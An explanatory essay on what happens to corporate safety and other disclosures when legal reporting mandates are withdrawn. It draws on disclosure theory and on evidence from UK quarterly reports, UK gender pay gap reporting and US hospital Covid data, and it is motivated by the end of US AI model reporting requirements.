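# What happens to safety disclosures when a legal reporting mandate is withdrawn

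## The question, the terms and what theory predicts

Governments often require firms to report on the dangers of what they do, such as the chemicals a plant stores or the side effects of a drug. A mandate is a legal duty to report specified information to a government body or to the public. The question is whether firms keep reporting when a mandate ends. It arises for artificial intelligence because in January 2025 the US government revoked an executive order that had required reports on the most powerful AI models. AI developers could then decide for themselves how much to disclose, wherever no other law applied. Firms in older industries have faced the same choice, and what they did is some guide to what AI developers may do.

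People often confuse two questions about what happens after a mandate is withdrawn. One is whether firms continue the reports that used to be compulsory. The other is whether the disclosures they already made voluntarily grow or shrink. Suppose a manufacturer had to send its accident figures to a regulator and also chose to publish a yearly safety review. After repeal, it might stop sending the figures and print some of them in the review, or it might drop both. A study that counted only one kind of disclosure could miss either the end of the reports to the regulator or the additions to the review.

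### Forms of withdrawal and kinds of report

Withdrawal means the end of a mandate. A legislature can repeal the law or let it expire, and a court can strike it down. A government can also suspend the law for a time, or keep it but announce that nobody will enforce it.

How a mandate is withdrawn affects what a firm does next. After a repeal, the firm can dismantle its reporting system at little risk. After a suspension with an end date, or an expiry that everyone takes for an oversight, it may have to rebuild the system within the year. If a court struck the mandate down, a higher court may reverse the ruling. Non-enforcement gives the firm the least security, because the duty still exists and a later government may enforce it, perhaps even for the years when it went unenforced. Other things equal, firms should continue more of their reporting after a suspension than after a repeal, so a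 case of suspension is weak evidence about repeal.

Reports also differ in their recipient, meaning the agency, investors or public that receives a report and can use it. Some reports are public, like a figure in a company's accounts, while others go in confidence to a single office. Customers and investors can't see whether a firm is still filing confidential reports, so its decision to continue or stop usually doesn't affect how they treat it.

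A periodic report is due on a known date each quarter or year, so a missing one is easy to notice. An incident report describes a specific failure, breach or harmful event, and often nobody outside the firm knows that one is due. Incident reports also consist almost entirely of adverse information, meaning information that makes the firm disclosing it look worse or exposes it to penalties or lawsuits.

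### Unraveling

Economic theory starts from an optimistic result. Under certain conditions firms will disclose everything without a mandate, and ending one would change nothing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie about it. If the seller claims a box has at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If the label is blank, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who understands this does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved nearly the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and described the buyer's attitude as one of "extreme skepticism".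 Economists call this result unraveling, meaning that firms disclose without being required to because outsiders treat silence as bad news.

An example with five firms shows the mechanism and how the cost of disclosure can stop it. The firms are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Outsiders know the values but not which firm has which, so they value any silent firm at the average worth of the silent firms. A firm can prove its worth at a cost, and does so if its worth minus that cost exceeds this average. This is the decision rule in Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University teaching notes. The table starts with every firm silent and shows, at each step, whether the most valuable silent firm would gain by disclosing.

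| Firms still silent | Price of silence | Best silent firm, after a cost of 5 | Best silent firm, after a cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 95, discloses | 85, discloses |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 75, discloses | 65, discloses |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 55, discloses | 45, discloses |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 35, discloses | 25, stays silent |
| 20 | 20 | 15, stays silent | |

If disclosure costs 5, the best firm can prove that it is worth 100 and keep 95, which is more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. Once it discloses, the average value of the four silent firms falls to 50. The firm worth 80 then gains by disclosing too, because it would keep 75. Each disclosure lowers the price that the remaining silent firms can get. This continues until only the worst firm is left, and it stays silent because it would have to pay 5 to prove that it is worth 20.

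With a cost of 15, the first three firms still disclose, though the third gains only 5 by doing so. The process then stops, leaving two firms silent, because the firm worth 40 would keep 25 if it disclosed and gets 30 if it says nothing.

When disclosure costs 5, only one firm stays silent, and outsiders can work out what it is worth. When disclosure costs 15, two firms stay silent and outsiders value both at 30, which is 10 too high for one and 10 too low for the other. In either case, a safety regulator would be less satisfied than an investor, because an inspector who has worked out that the silent plant is the worst of five still doesn't know which valve leaks.

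The outcome can also depend on how many firms are reporting at the start, which a mandate changes. Suppose that all five have been reporting by law, that a report costs 15, and that outsiders assume any firm that stops is the worst one. The firm worth 40 keeps 25 after paying for a report but would be valued at 20 if it stopped, so it continues, and only the worst firm stops reporting. The same five firms with the same costs can therefore settle with either one or two silent, and the end of a mandate leaves them closer to the outcome with only one silent.

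Smith notes that costly disclosure may have more than one resting point, but has only one if firms' values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Smith also proves that where there are two, no firm does worse at the one with less disclosure. In the example, the worst firm gets 30 there instead of 20, the firm worth 40 gets 30 instead of 25, and the other three get the same as before. Firms that can coordinate therefore have a reason to disclose less.

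### Where unraveling fails

The example has already shown that the cost of disclosure is the obstacle. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia worked out its effect in 1983. In Smith's version of the model, if firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, firms stay silent when their value is below twice the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 5, the bottom tenth of firms stay silent; at 15, the bottom 30 per cent do; and at 50, they all do. Grossman had already conceded that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and said that readers should treat any policy conclusion from it "with extreme caution".

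Besides the cost of preparing and checking a report, a firm may lose business when competitors read it. Smith explains that this depends on the news. A firm that reveals a saving specific to its own production may deter rivals, while one that reveals strong demand for a common product attracts them. Safety reports can also lead to penalties and lawsuits, which weigh most on the firms with the worst news. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes the same cost for every firm. Smith lists this simplification as a common criticism. A legal protection for reporting, meaning a rule that shields a firm from liability, penalties or publication when it reports, reduces this part of the cost. If the protection came with the mandate, it may also end with it, which would make reporting riskier for firms once it is optional.

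Firms may also withhold information because outsiders can't be sure they have it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would do the business no harm. One answer is that some managers don't have the information and can't prove that they don't, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose disclosure is free for the five firms, but each has an even chance of never having measured its own worth. Outsiders must now allow for silent firms that don't know their worth, which are worth 60 on average. They therefore value a silent firm at about 51, and the two lowest firms stay silent whenever they know their worth. If the chance of not knowing were only one in ten, that value would fall to about 34. Among firms that know their worth, the one worth 40 would then disclose and only the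 lowest would stay silent.

Dye's problem applies directly to safety testing. When a mandate requires firms to run a test and report the result, everyone knows the result exists. Once the mandate ends, a firm that reports nothing may have stopped testing, or it may still be testing and letting people assume it has stopped. Incident reports leave doubt about whether there is anything to report even under a mandate, since a year without reports may have been a year without accidents.

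Unraveling also needs an audience that notices silence and assumes the worst, which many people don't do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had volunteers play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average.

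Feedback can correct a misreading of a company's silence. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2025) studies American streetcar companies in the 1890s, a new industry that needed outside capital. Several companies at first withheld their earnings from investors, but almost all of them began publishing them shortly afterwards, a change the paper attributes to learning. An investor who misreads a company's silence can find out from the next set of results, whereas the neighbours of a chemical plant may get feedback only once in a generation, through an accident.

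A long-standing mandate may even leave people with little practice at interpreting a missing figure, because the law has always required disclosure. In a model by the accounting theorist Jeremy Bertomeu, an unregulated market becomes more transparent over time, while paternalistic regulation can produce cycles in which excessive optimism follows high compliance.

Some recipients can't act on what they read. Milgrom noticed that his game has a solution in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman says nothing useful. He set it aside as unreasonable, because a buyer would hardly ignore precise information about a purchase. But an agency might have to ignore safety reports if it has lost its legal authority or the staff who used to read them.

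Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the many facts the salesman holds. In his solution, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, as many as the buyer can absorb, and leaves out the rest. On this account, a firm could keep publishing a safety report of the usual length every year after the mandate is withdrawn, but omit the adverse information.

### Why reports might outlast a mandate

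A firm that has complied with a mandate for some years has already spent money on hiring people, installing software and deciding what to count. That money is gone whether or not it keeps reporting, so the firm only has to decide whether the next report is worth its own, smaller cost. In the five-firm example, three firms disclose when a report costs 15. If years of compliance have cut the cost to 5, four firms will disclose after the mandate ends. This saving should shrink as staff leave and systems age, so sunk costs are more likely to produce a slow decline in disclosure than a permanent habit.

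Outsiders' expectations may keep firms reporting for longer. Lenders, insurers and customers who regularly use a reported figure will ask why it is missing, and a firm that stops reporting while its competitors continue has to explain itself. This pressure works for public, periodic reports, but it does much less for confidential ones and little for reports of incidents that outsiders never hear about.

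Firms may also fear that the mandate will return. Some will keep the reporting system running to avoid having to rebuild it. Others will report voluntarily to try to persuade legislators that no new law is necessary, though they will have less reason to do so once a new law seems less likely.

The models may understate disclosure of bad news. Smith observes that managers publish unfavourable forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Smith suggests, among other explanations, that candour builds a manager's reputation and that managers fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Neither motive depends on a reporting mandate. The law against lying doesn't depend on one either, and Grossman distinguished it from laws that compel disclosure. His argument assumes that lying is banned, so a government that also stopped enforcing that ban would remove one of the conditions for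 unraveling.

### Why reports might fall below their old level

Early volunteers are firms that already reported before the mandate existed. When it ends, they may return to their old practice, but economists and psychologists have suggested that they could report less than they did before it, through an effect called crowding out. A rule backed by penalties may displace the sense of obligation that originally led firms to report, and that sense of obligation may not return when the rule is withdrawn.

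The standard evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (less than three dollars) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres, the control group, charged nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres cancelled the fine.

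The six centres averaged about 8 late pick-ups a week before the fine and about 16 while it was in force. The average didn't fall back after the fine ended, and was about 19 over the last four weeks. In the four control centres, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

Gneezy and Rustichini gave two explanations and said that they could not choose between them. The first is about information. Parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and the small fine persuaded them that nothing worse would follow. They still believed this after the fine was removed. The second, which they summarised as "Once a commodity, always a commodity", is about norms. Parents had treated the teacher's patience as a kindness that they should not abuse, but the fine led them to see it as a service with a price, and they continued to see it that way after the fine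 was removed.

Both apply easily to firms. When a regulator lets late or thin reports pass without penalty, companies that see this learn that the consequences are mild. A company that once reported out of professional duty may also have handed the job to its compliance department, which has no reason to continue once the mandate is withdrawn.

The evidence is mixed, however. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres and found the same pattern, with lateness rising significantly further after the fine ended. Families who had been late most often at the start also increased their lateness most. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price*, described the situation to people in an online survey, who expected to be late less often when there was a fine. They also found no sign of the shift in moral attitudes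 that had been proposed to explain the original result. Survey answers about an imagined day-care centre are weaker evidence than parents' behaviour in a real one, but the disagreement counts against treating crowding out as a general law.

Parents also differ from firms. The fine made parents' behaviour worse from the start, whereas a reporting mandate usually increases reporting while it lasts. Only the last stage of the study, when the fine was removed and the old restraint did not return, resembles the withdrawal of a mandate, and it lasted just four weeks. Crowding out is best taken as a warning that reporting could fall below its pre-mandate level after a mandate is withdrawn.

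Theory does not settle how withdrawing a mandate affects disclosures that were already voluntary. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, modelled several informed parties addressing one audience. They found that when disclosure is costly, one party's disclosure substitutes for another's under some conditions. This suggests that firms would volunteer more when compulsory information disappears, but less where there is a remaining mandate, meaning another state, foreign or agency law that still requires much of the same information. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), however, showed in *Disclosing to Informed Traders* that public information can draw out more voluntary disclosure. If this holds here, withdrawing a mandate could reduce both compulsory and voluntary disclosure.

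### How to read the evidence

The simplest measure is the retention rate, the share of firms that reported under a mandate and still report after its withdrawal. Suppose 200 firms reported under a mandate and 150 still do two years after it ended, a retention rate of 75 per cent. If 60 of the 200 had reported voluntarily before the mandate and all 60 continued, then 90 of the 140 firms that began reporting because of the mandate remain, or 64 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide for an industry in which few firms reported before the law required it. If sunk costs lead firms to keep reporting for a while, a count after six months will overstate long-run retention.

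A retention rate can't show what withdrawal caused without a comparison group. Firms also stop reporting because they merge or close, and start because an accident has made the public nervous. The best comparison group is similar firms whose mandate stayed in force. In Haifa, the comparison group was the four day-care centres without a fine. If lateness had doubled there too, researchers could not have attributed the increase to the fine. Few withdrawals leave a comparison group like this, because a national law usually ends for everyone on the same day.

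When a firm keeps disclosing after a mandate is withdrawn, the easiest explanation to overlook is that another mandate still applies. A firm that must still compile the same figures for a foreign regulator will often go on publishing them at home, since the work is already done. Its continued disclosure is evidence of the foreign law's reach, but very little evidence of the firm's own willingness to report. The useful cases are those in which no such law existed, or in which it covered only some firms.

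Researchers need to check what reports contain as well as how many there are. The number of reports may hold steady while adverse information disappears from them, as Milgrom's example of the salesman suggests. Shorter reports, on the other hand, may have lost nothing of value. Grossman argued that broad disclosure laws, backed by the threat of lawsuits, push sellers to disclose so much material, some of it irrelevant, that buyers can't pick out what matters. He accepted that such laws help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with a house, which may have any of a great many defects. Buyers of new technologies are often in that position. To tell a useful cut from a harmful one, a researcher has to compare the same items before and after the mandate is withdrawn, especially the unflattering ones.

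The hardest problem is that withdrawal often destroys the data needed to measure its effect. The agency that received the reports usually also counted them, and when the duty ends it may close the database or lose the staff who maintained it. Researchers can easily find the firms that still publish, but they have no reports to count from those that stopped. When incident reports stop, researchers can't tell whether the incidents stopped too, so they must look for a second record that the withdrawal did not affect, such as court files, insurance claims or another agency's register. Without such a record, they can't use a fall in reports to prove either that firms are hiding something or that they are safe.

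## British company reports after two requirements were lifted

Listed companies put their financial reports on their own websites, so researchers can still count the reports after a regulator stops requiring them. This makes the end of compulsory quarterly reporting in Britain one of the best measured withdrawals of any mandate, although the reports covered trading, not safety. Researchers know which companies reported before the mandate, which began because of it and which stopped when it ended. Britain also suspended gender pay gap reporting in 2020, and official counts exist for the years before and after.

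### The interim management statement

Before 2007, British listed companies had to publish results twice a year. Between those dates they had to announce any news that mattered to investors, and some did so in "trading statements", short updates on sales and similar figures. The European Commission wanted quarterly accounts throughout the EU, but several governments, including Britain's, objected. *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) describes the compromise, a report on the first and third quarters called the interim management statement. A company had to explain the period's main events and describe its financial position in general terms, but didn't have to include a balance sheet or an income statement. The duty applied in the UK to financial years beginning on or after 20 January 2007. Companies that already reported quarterly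 could continue to do so.

The EU reversed this policy in 2013, hoping to cut companies' costs and encourage long-term investment. John Kay, an economist who reviewed British share markets for the government, had recommended the same change a year earlier. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, dropped the requirement on 7 November 2014, a year before the EU's deadline.

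Companies still had to announce price-sensitive news promptly, so they could not use the change to hide a disaster. Those that kept reporting quarterly faced much the same liability as before. Investors could still sue over a misleading report, but only if a manager had acted knowingly or recklessly.

### The first year without the mandate

Forty-five companies, about 9 per cent of the sample, had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019), a fuller paper by the same researchers, compares them with the 471 that continued. (The 2017 study gives 471 as the whole sample, but its figure of "less than 9%" fits only a total of 516.) The researchers checked companies' reports by hand because commercial databases fill in estimated quarterly figures where companies published none. They left out financial companies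 and those with assets under £10 million.

| | Stopped (45 companies) | Continued (471 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Early volunteers | 20% | 22% |
| Gave a public forecast of earnings or sales the year before | 51% | 72% |
| Shares traded in the United States | 7% | 7% |
| Average return on assets | 1% | 3% |

Only nine of the 45 companies that stopped reporting were early volunteers, but early volunteers were almost as rare among the companies that continued. The table therefore doesn't support the inference Pozen and colleagues drew from the nine, that the companies that continued were more inclined to disclose in general. After seven years of compulsory reports, about 92 per cent of early volunteers kept reporting, as did about 91 per cent of the companies that had begun only because of the mandate.

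Forecasts, known in the trade as guidance, were a better predictor of which companies stopped issuing the reports. The 2017 study describes those that stopped as companies that gave no guidance. In the later data, about half of them did give it, still well below the share among companies that continued. Companies that stopped were also smaller, with a typical market value about half that of the others. Size mattered less once the researchers allowed for guidance, which large companies give more often.

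Energy companies were the largest group among those that stopped issuing quarterly reports. Oil prices had fallen and many of these companies made heavy losses in 2015, so they may have wanted to publish bad news less often. They also invest over very long periods, which gives them a reason to find quarterly reports unhelpful. Across all industries, the companies that stopped did not differ from the rest in profitability by a statistically significant amount, so the study found no general sign that companies stopped to hide poor results.

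Pozen and colleagues offer possible reasons why so few companies stopped reporting, based partly on interviews. Companies already had a process for producing the reports, and with no set format they could keep them short. Without a regular report, managers would have had to make more one-off announcements in response to events, and they preferred to choose the timing themselves. Some worried that investors would take silence as a sign of trouble, which is the reasoning behind unraveling. In businesses with uneven sales, such as shops and computer games, managers may also have seen a need for quarterly comparisons.

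The researchers also suggested that companies were influenced by the United States, where quarterly reporting is compulsory and some British companies have competitors or a second listing. A US listing could leave a company under a mandate to report quarterly, but this can't explain much here, because the same small proportion of each group had shares traded in the US. Foreign private issuers, the category that covers most foreign companies listed there, are also allowed to report half-yearly, as the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) observed in remarks quoted in Nuthall's *US mulls end to quarterly reporting*.

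Nallareddy and colleagues counted the analysts, the specialists who follow companies and forecast their earnings, covering each company before and after the change. Stopping made a company roughly 35 to 55 percentage points more likely to lose analysts, depending on the statistical controls. The estimate comes from a few dozen companies, but it held up when the researchers compared those that stopped with companies of similar size, industry and guidance. The remaining analysts' forecasts did not become measurably less accurate, so they had probably found the information elsewhere.

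### How little the reports contained

Companies were able to keep publishing partly because their reports had come to contain so little, a decline that took place while reporting was still compulsory. In 2005, before the mandate, 82 early volunteers gave both sales and earnings figures in their quarterly reports, about half of the companies then reporting. In 2007 the number was still 81. By 2010 it had fallen to 33, or 19 per cent of early volunteers. Among companies that began reporting because of the mandate, only about 4 per cent ever gave both figures.

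Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that companies already publishing quarterly reports voluntarily before 2007 began to publish less once they saw that the regulator would accept a description in words. If so, the mandate led companies that had been doing more than it required to disclose less. This resembles crowding out, except that it began before the mandate was withdrawn. However, the financial crisis happened at the same time, and the researchers had no comparison group because the other companies had published no quarterly reports before 2007.

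They also read the 2010 reports of 100 randomly chosen companies. Ten contained both an income statement and a balance sheet. Another 47 gave neither sales nor earnings but included some other figures, such as industry-specific measures, and 36 had only words, such as a sentence confirming the forecast for the year. The reports averaged five pages and ranged from one page to 40.

Forecasts, which no rule required, became more common over the same years. The share of early volunteers giving them rose from 30 per cent in 2005 to 53 per cent in 2010, and the share among the other companies rose almost identically. Many companies had begun to issue a forecast at the start of the year and update it in each quarterly report. The compulsory reports therefore came to contain fewer figures, but they also gave companies a convenient place to disclose forecasts voluntarily.

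The companies that continued reporting after 2014 still produced mostly descriptive reports, and a large proportion still gave forecasts. The 91 per cent retention rate therefore measures companies' willingness to continue a short document that they could write largely as they liked. It is weak evidence about how many would continue a long technical report with a fixed list of unwelcome questions.

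### The later decline

The Investment Association's *Quarterly reporting falls as companies focus on the long-term* (2017) reported that, as of September 2017, 43 companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, no longer reported quarterly. Neither did 167 companies in the FTSE 250, which covers the next 250 by size. That left 140 of the 350 companies, or 40 per cent, still reporting quarterly.

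The two counts measure different things, so they don't show that the share of companies that had stopped quarterly reporting rose from 9 per cent to 60 per cent in under two years. The FTSE indices cover only larger listed companies and include banks and other financial companies, which the academic study left out. The academic researchers counted even a brief trading update as a quarterly report, but the Investment Association didn't say in its announcement what it counted.

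The two counts also differ for October 2016. According to the association, the number of companies reporting quarterly had fallen since that month by 19 per cent in the FTSE 100 and 25 per cent in the FTSE 250. Its figures imply that about 70 FTSE 100 companies and 111 FTSE 250 companies were still reporting quarterly in October 2016, so about 30 of the largest 100 were already not doing so. But Nallareddy and colleagues found that 9 per cent of the companies in their sample had stopped by then. Differences in method and sample must account for much of the gap.

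The fall within the association's own figures is better evidence of decline. Over about eleven months, roughly a fifth of the companies still reporting in one index and a quarter in the other stopped. That is a faster rate than the academic study found for the first year. These companies were also large, whereas the first to stop had mostly been small.

The association was not neutral, as it had been campaigning since March 2016 for companies to stop issuing these reports. It represents British fund managers, who are among the main recipients. IAS Plus' *Investment Association calls on companies to cease quarterly reporting* (2016) quotes the association's complaint that the reports were "often largely formulaic" and took up time its members needed to judge a company's long-term health. The association also asked any company that kept issuing the reports to explain publicly why, whereas the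 pressure usually falls on companies that stop reporting.

The association credited its campaign for the decline. Companies may also have been gradually dropping a practice the law no longer required, and it's impossible to separate the two causes from the figures. Investors also found the reports empty and had little reason to defend them, which probably contributed to the decline. A similar decline is less likely where the recipients still want the information.

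This distinction matters for a current American proposal. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, with the same types of disclosure (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). It was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised the SEC's case for it. A lawyers' briefing, Mondaq's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting*, offers American companies the British experience as a guide and cites the finding that fewer than 10 per cent of companies stopped reporting quarterly, which covers only the first year or so.

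### Gender pay gap reports in 2020

Since 2017, British employers with 250 or more staff have had to publish annual pay figures on a government website, including the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay. The law sets how the figures are calculated, so an employer can't replace an awkward number with a description.

On 24 March 2020, as the first Covid lockdown began, the authorities announced that they would not enforce that year's duty to report gender pay gaps. Private employers had less than two weeks before their deadline. Official guidance, *Gender pay gap reporting changes to enforcement*, describes enforcement as "suspended entirely" for that round of reports. Nothing suggested that the change was permanent, and the duty returned the following year.

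The Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023) gives the share of covered employers that reported, including those that reported late.

| Reporting year | Private and voluntary sector | Public sector | All employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 2018–19 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2019–20 (suspended) | 61.1% | 79.3% | 64.1% |
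| 2020–21 | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

The 64.1 per cent figure for the suspended year overstates how many employers chose to report, because many had filed before they knew they had a choice. Jones, Kaya and Papps (2022), in *The Ongoing Impact of Gender Pay Gap Transparency Legislation*, found that of the employers that had reported the year before, 27 per cent had already filed when the suspension came, 35 per cent filed afterwards and 38 per cent never did. So about 48 per cent of those that had not yet filed went on to report.

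Even that figure may be too high, because the database records only an employer's latest submission. An employer that filed early and later corrected an error would count as having filed after the suspension. Employers had probably also finished much of the work by late March. The trade magazine Employee Benefits noted that the work often involves payroll, personnel, legal and publicity staff. A suspension announced at the start of the reporting year would have been a harder test of employers' willingness to report, because they could have avoided all of this work.

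The total also depends on when the reports were counted. Shortly after the 2020 deadline, Personnel Today cited a figure of 5,081 employers, compared with 10,828 by the deadline a year earlier. By April 2021, it put the total for the suspended year at 6,154, so about a thousand employers had reported late even though they were no longer required to report.

Jones and colleagues also compared the employers that did not file with those that had filed before the suspension. Public bodies made up 10 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second. Employers that did not file were more often in distribution, hotels and restaurants (21 per cent against 13 per cent) and tended to be smaller. In the past, they had filed about eight days before the deadline on average, whereas the other group had filed about 62 days before it.

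The silent employers' earlier pay gaps were not clearly worse. Their average gap was 13.6 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant, and on the median measure their gap was smaller. This doesn't rule out selective silence, because the comparison group had filed under the mandate. The figures therefore can't show whether employers that reported voluntarily afterwards had better figures than those that didn't report. BloombergQuint's *In Pay Gap Between Women and Men, Britain Keeps Score* warned that companies with improving figures had more reason to publish.

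Although this suspension was temporary, the share of employers that kept reporting was far smaller than the share of companies that kept issuing quarterly reports once these were no longer compulsory. The pandemic is the obvious reason, since many workplaces had closed and managers had more urgent problems. Pay gap reports also lacked a regular professional audience like the analysts who follow listed companies. Public interest had fallen too. Google searches on the subject were more than 14 times as frequent when employers first published their figures as in March 2020, so an employer that didn't report could expect few people to notice.

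Reporting recovered almost completely once enforcement returned, though fewer employers met the 2021 deadline than had met the 2019 one, despite a six-month extension to 5 October. The Government Equalities Office concluded that most employers would stop calculating and publishing the figures without the regulations, citing the fall in 2020 and the number of employers that had reported voluntarily before the law existed.

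The missed year may also have affected pay. Jones and colleagues found that by 2021–22 the average pay gap had narrowed by 0.8 percentage points more among employers that filed before the suspension than among those that did not, a difference of about 6 per cent. The two groups' gaps had previously followed similar paths, and the result held after adjusting for how each industry fared during the pandemic. The effect was strongest in workforces with few women, where managers had perhaps focused on the gap mainly when they had to publish it.

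## Hospital respiratory reports, voluntary for six months in 2024

The pay gap suspension came during a lockdown, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in reporting was due to the missing mandate. American hospitals went through a similar sequence in calmer conditions. Until 30 April 2024 they had to send the federal government data on their Covid patients. Reporting was voluntary for the next six months and became mandatory again on 1 November. The reporting system and the recipient stayed the same, and the form changed only in the last few weeks.

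### What hospitals had to report

Hospitals reported how many patients they admitted with Covid and, later, influenza, along with their total and occupied beds and their supplies of protective equipment such as masks and gowns. The figures went to the National Healthcare Safety Network, a database at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A hospital could fill in a web form or upload a file. State authorities, hospital associations and hospital chains could also upload data for many hospitals at once, according to the CDC's guidance page, *COVID-19 Hospital Data Reporting* (2024).

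From 2 September 2020, reporting was a condition of taking part in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, according to the CDC training session *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data* (2024). CMS, which runs Medicare, can expel a hospital that doesn't report, and few hospitals could do without the income. The federal health department, HHS, also published a *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Report* showing how complete each hospital's reports were.

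CMS had set the end date of 30 April 2024 in an earlier rule, so hospitals had advance notice. Hospitals already had fewer items to report by then, as the number had fallen from 62 to 44 in May 2023, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. When the mandate ended, the CDC "strongly" encouraged hospitals to continue reporting and kept every submission method open.

The mandate that began in November requires hospitals to report 48 items. It kept the questions about Covid and influenza, added respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is most dangerous to infants and old people, and made the questions about supplies optional.

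### How many kept reporting

From September 2020 to December 2023, when reporting was mandatory, more than 90 per cent of hospitals in the median state reported their Covid admissions, according to *Extrapolating Sentinel Surveillance Information to Estimate National COVID Hospital Admission Rates*.

The figures for the voluntary period are less authoritative. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina wrote in *Covid still high, mpox emergency, and parvovirus enters the chat* (Your Local Epidemiologist, 20 August 2024) that the share of hospitals reporting had fallen from 90 per cent to 38 per cent. A BNO News article of 6 September, reposted by a forum user called Nadica as *U.S. to resume mandatory reporting of COVID hospitalizations* (2024), put it at 33 per cent. Neither gave a source, but they may have used the CDC's dataset *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2024),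 which includes the percentage of hospitals reporting each item.

If about 90 per cent of hospitals reported under the mandate, these figures imply a retention rate of 37 to 42 per cent. That is less than half the rate for British quarterly reports after a year.

A survey by ONC, the government's health technology office, found a smaller drop, but it is a poor guide to the size of the drop. The share of hospitals that said they reported their capacity electronically fell from 68 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024. The 2023 figure is far below the 90 per cent or more that the CDC was receiving, so the survey must have measured something else. In 2024, 27 per cent of respondents didn't know whether or how their hospital submitted the data. Only about half of hospitals answered, and some probably did so in late April, before the mandate had ended.

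Voluntary reporting in 2024 can also be compared with reporting in 2020, before Medicare made it a condition. *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients* counted hospitals that reported to the same network on at least five days out of seven. The share was 35 per cent in April 2020, 57 per cent in May and 54 per cent from June to mid-July. The CDC's 2024 dataset includes any hospital that reported on at least one day in the week. If the 33 and 38 per cent figures come from that dataset, voluntary reporting in 2024 was at or below its level before the Medicare condition, even with a looser threshold. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but the early pandemic was also far more urgent, and federal officials were already pressing hospitals for data.

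Hospitals were much less willing to report RSV admissions, which they had never been required to report. According to Delphi's *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, only a tiny fraction of hospitals reported them before November 2024, so the data understate RSV admissions by a factor of perhaps 100. RSV is rare in summer, which may partly explain the low reporting. Even so, most of the hospitals that sent Covid data that summer were probably continuing a routine the mandate had created.

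ONC expected reporting to rebound once the mandate returned, but its July 2025 brief gave no figure for the months after 1 November. The size of the recovery is uncertain, although the CDC's records of missing states suggest it had begun by late October.

### Differences between states and hospitals

The archived copy of the CDC dataset lists the states and territories with no data each week. Massachusetts was missing from 21 weekly reports in a row, covering early May to late September. Minnesota was missing from 19 of the 25 reports covering full weeks of the voluntary period, and West Virginia from nine. All three were back by mid-October, after the CDC introduced the new form on 9 October. Several other places, including Washington state and Hawaii, were then missing for a week or two, perhaps because of the change of form. The last report before the mandate returned lacked only Guam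 and the Northern Mariana Islands.

The CDC doesn't say why every hospital in Massachusetts stopped reporting in the same week. One body, such as the state health department, may have been uploading data for all of them and stopped, which is more plausible than every hospital deciding separately. If so, bulk uploading made reporting easy for each hospital but also meant that one decision could remove a whole state from the national figures.

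State governments could also keep hospitals reporting. In July, Suffolk County (2024), on Long Island, was still publishing daily hospital figures, with a note that hospitals no longer reported to New York's health department on weekends or holidays, so hospitals there were evidently still compiling much of the information. New York never appears on the CDC's list of missing states, but neither do most other states, so its absence is weak evidence that state reporting sustained federal reporting.

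There is also little evidence about which types of hospital stopped reporting. In 2020, general hospitals with at least 100 beds reported most consistently and small hospitals less consistently. Rates were similar in cities and rural areas. In ONC's 2024 survey, members of hospital chains sent an average of 6.5 of eight kinds of public health report, compared with 5.9 for independent hospitals. For-profit hospitals sent 5.1 and non-profit hospitals 6.7. These averages combine compulsory and optional reports, so they can't show which hospitals stopped reporting in May. HHS used to publish compliance by type of hospital in its *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Summary*, but stopped updating it after 3 May 2024 because the mandate had ended.

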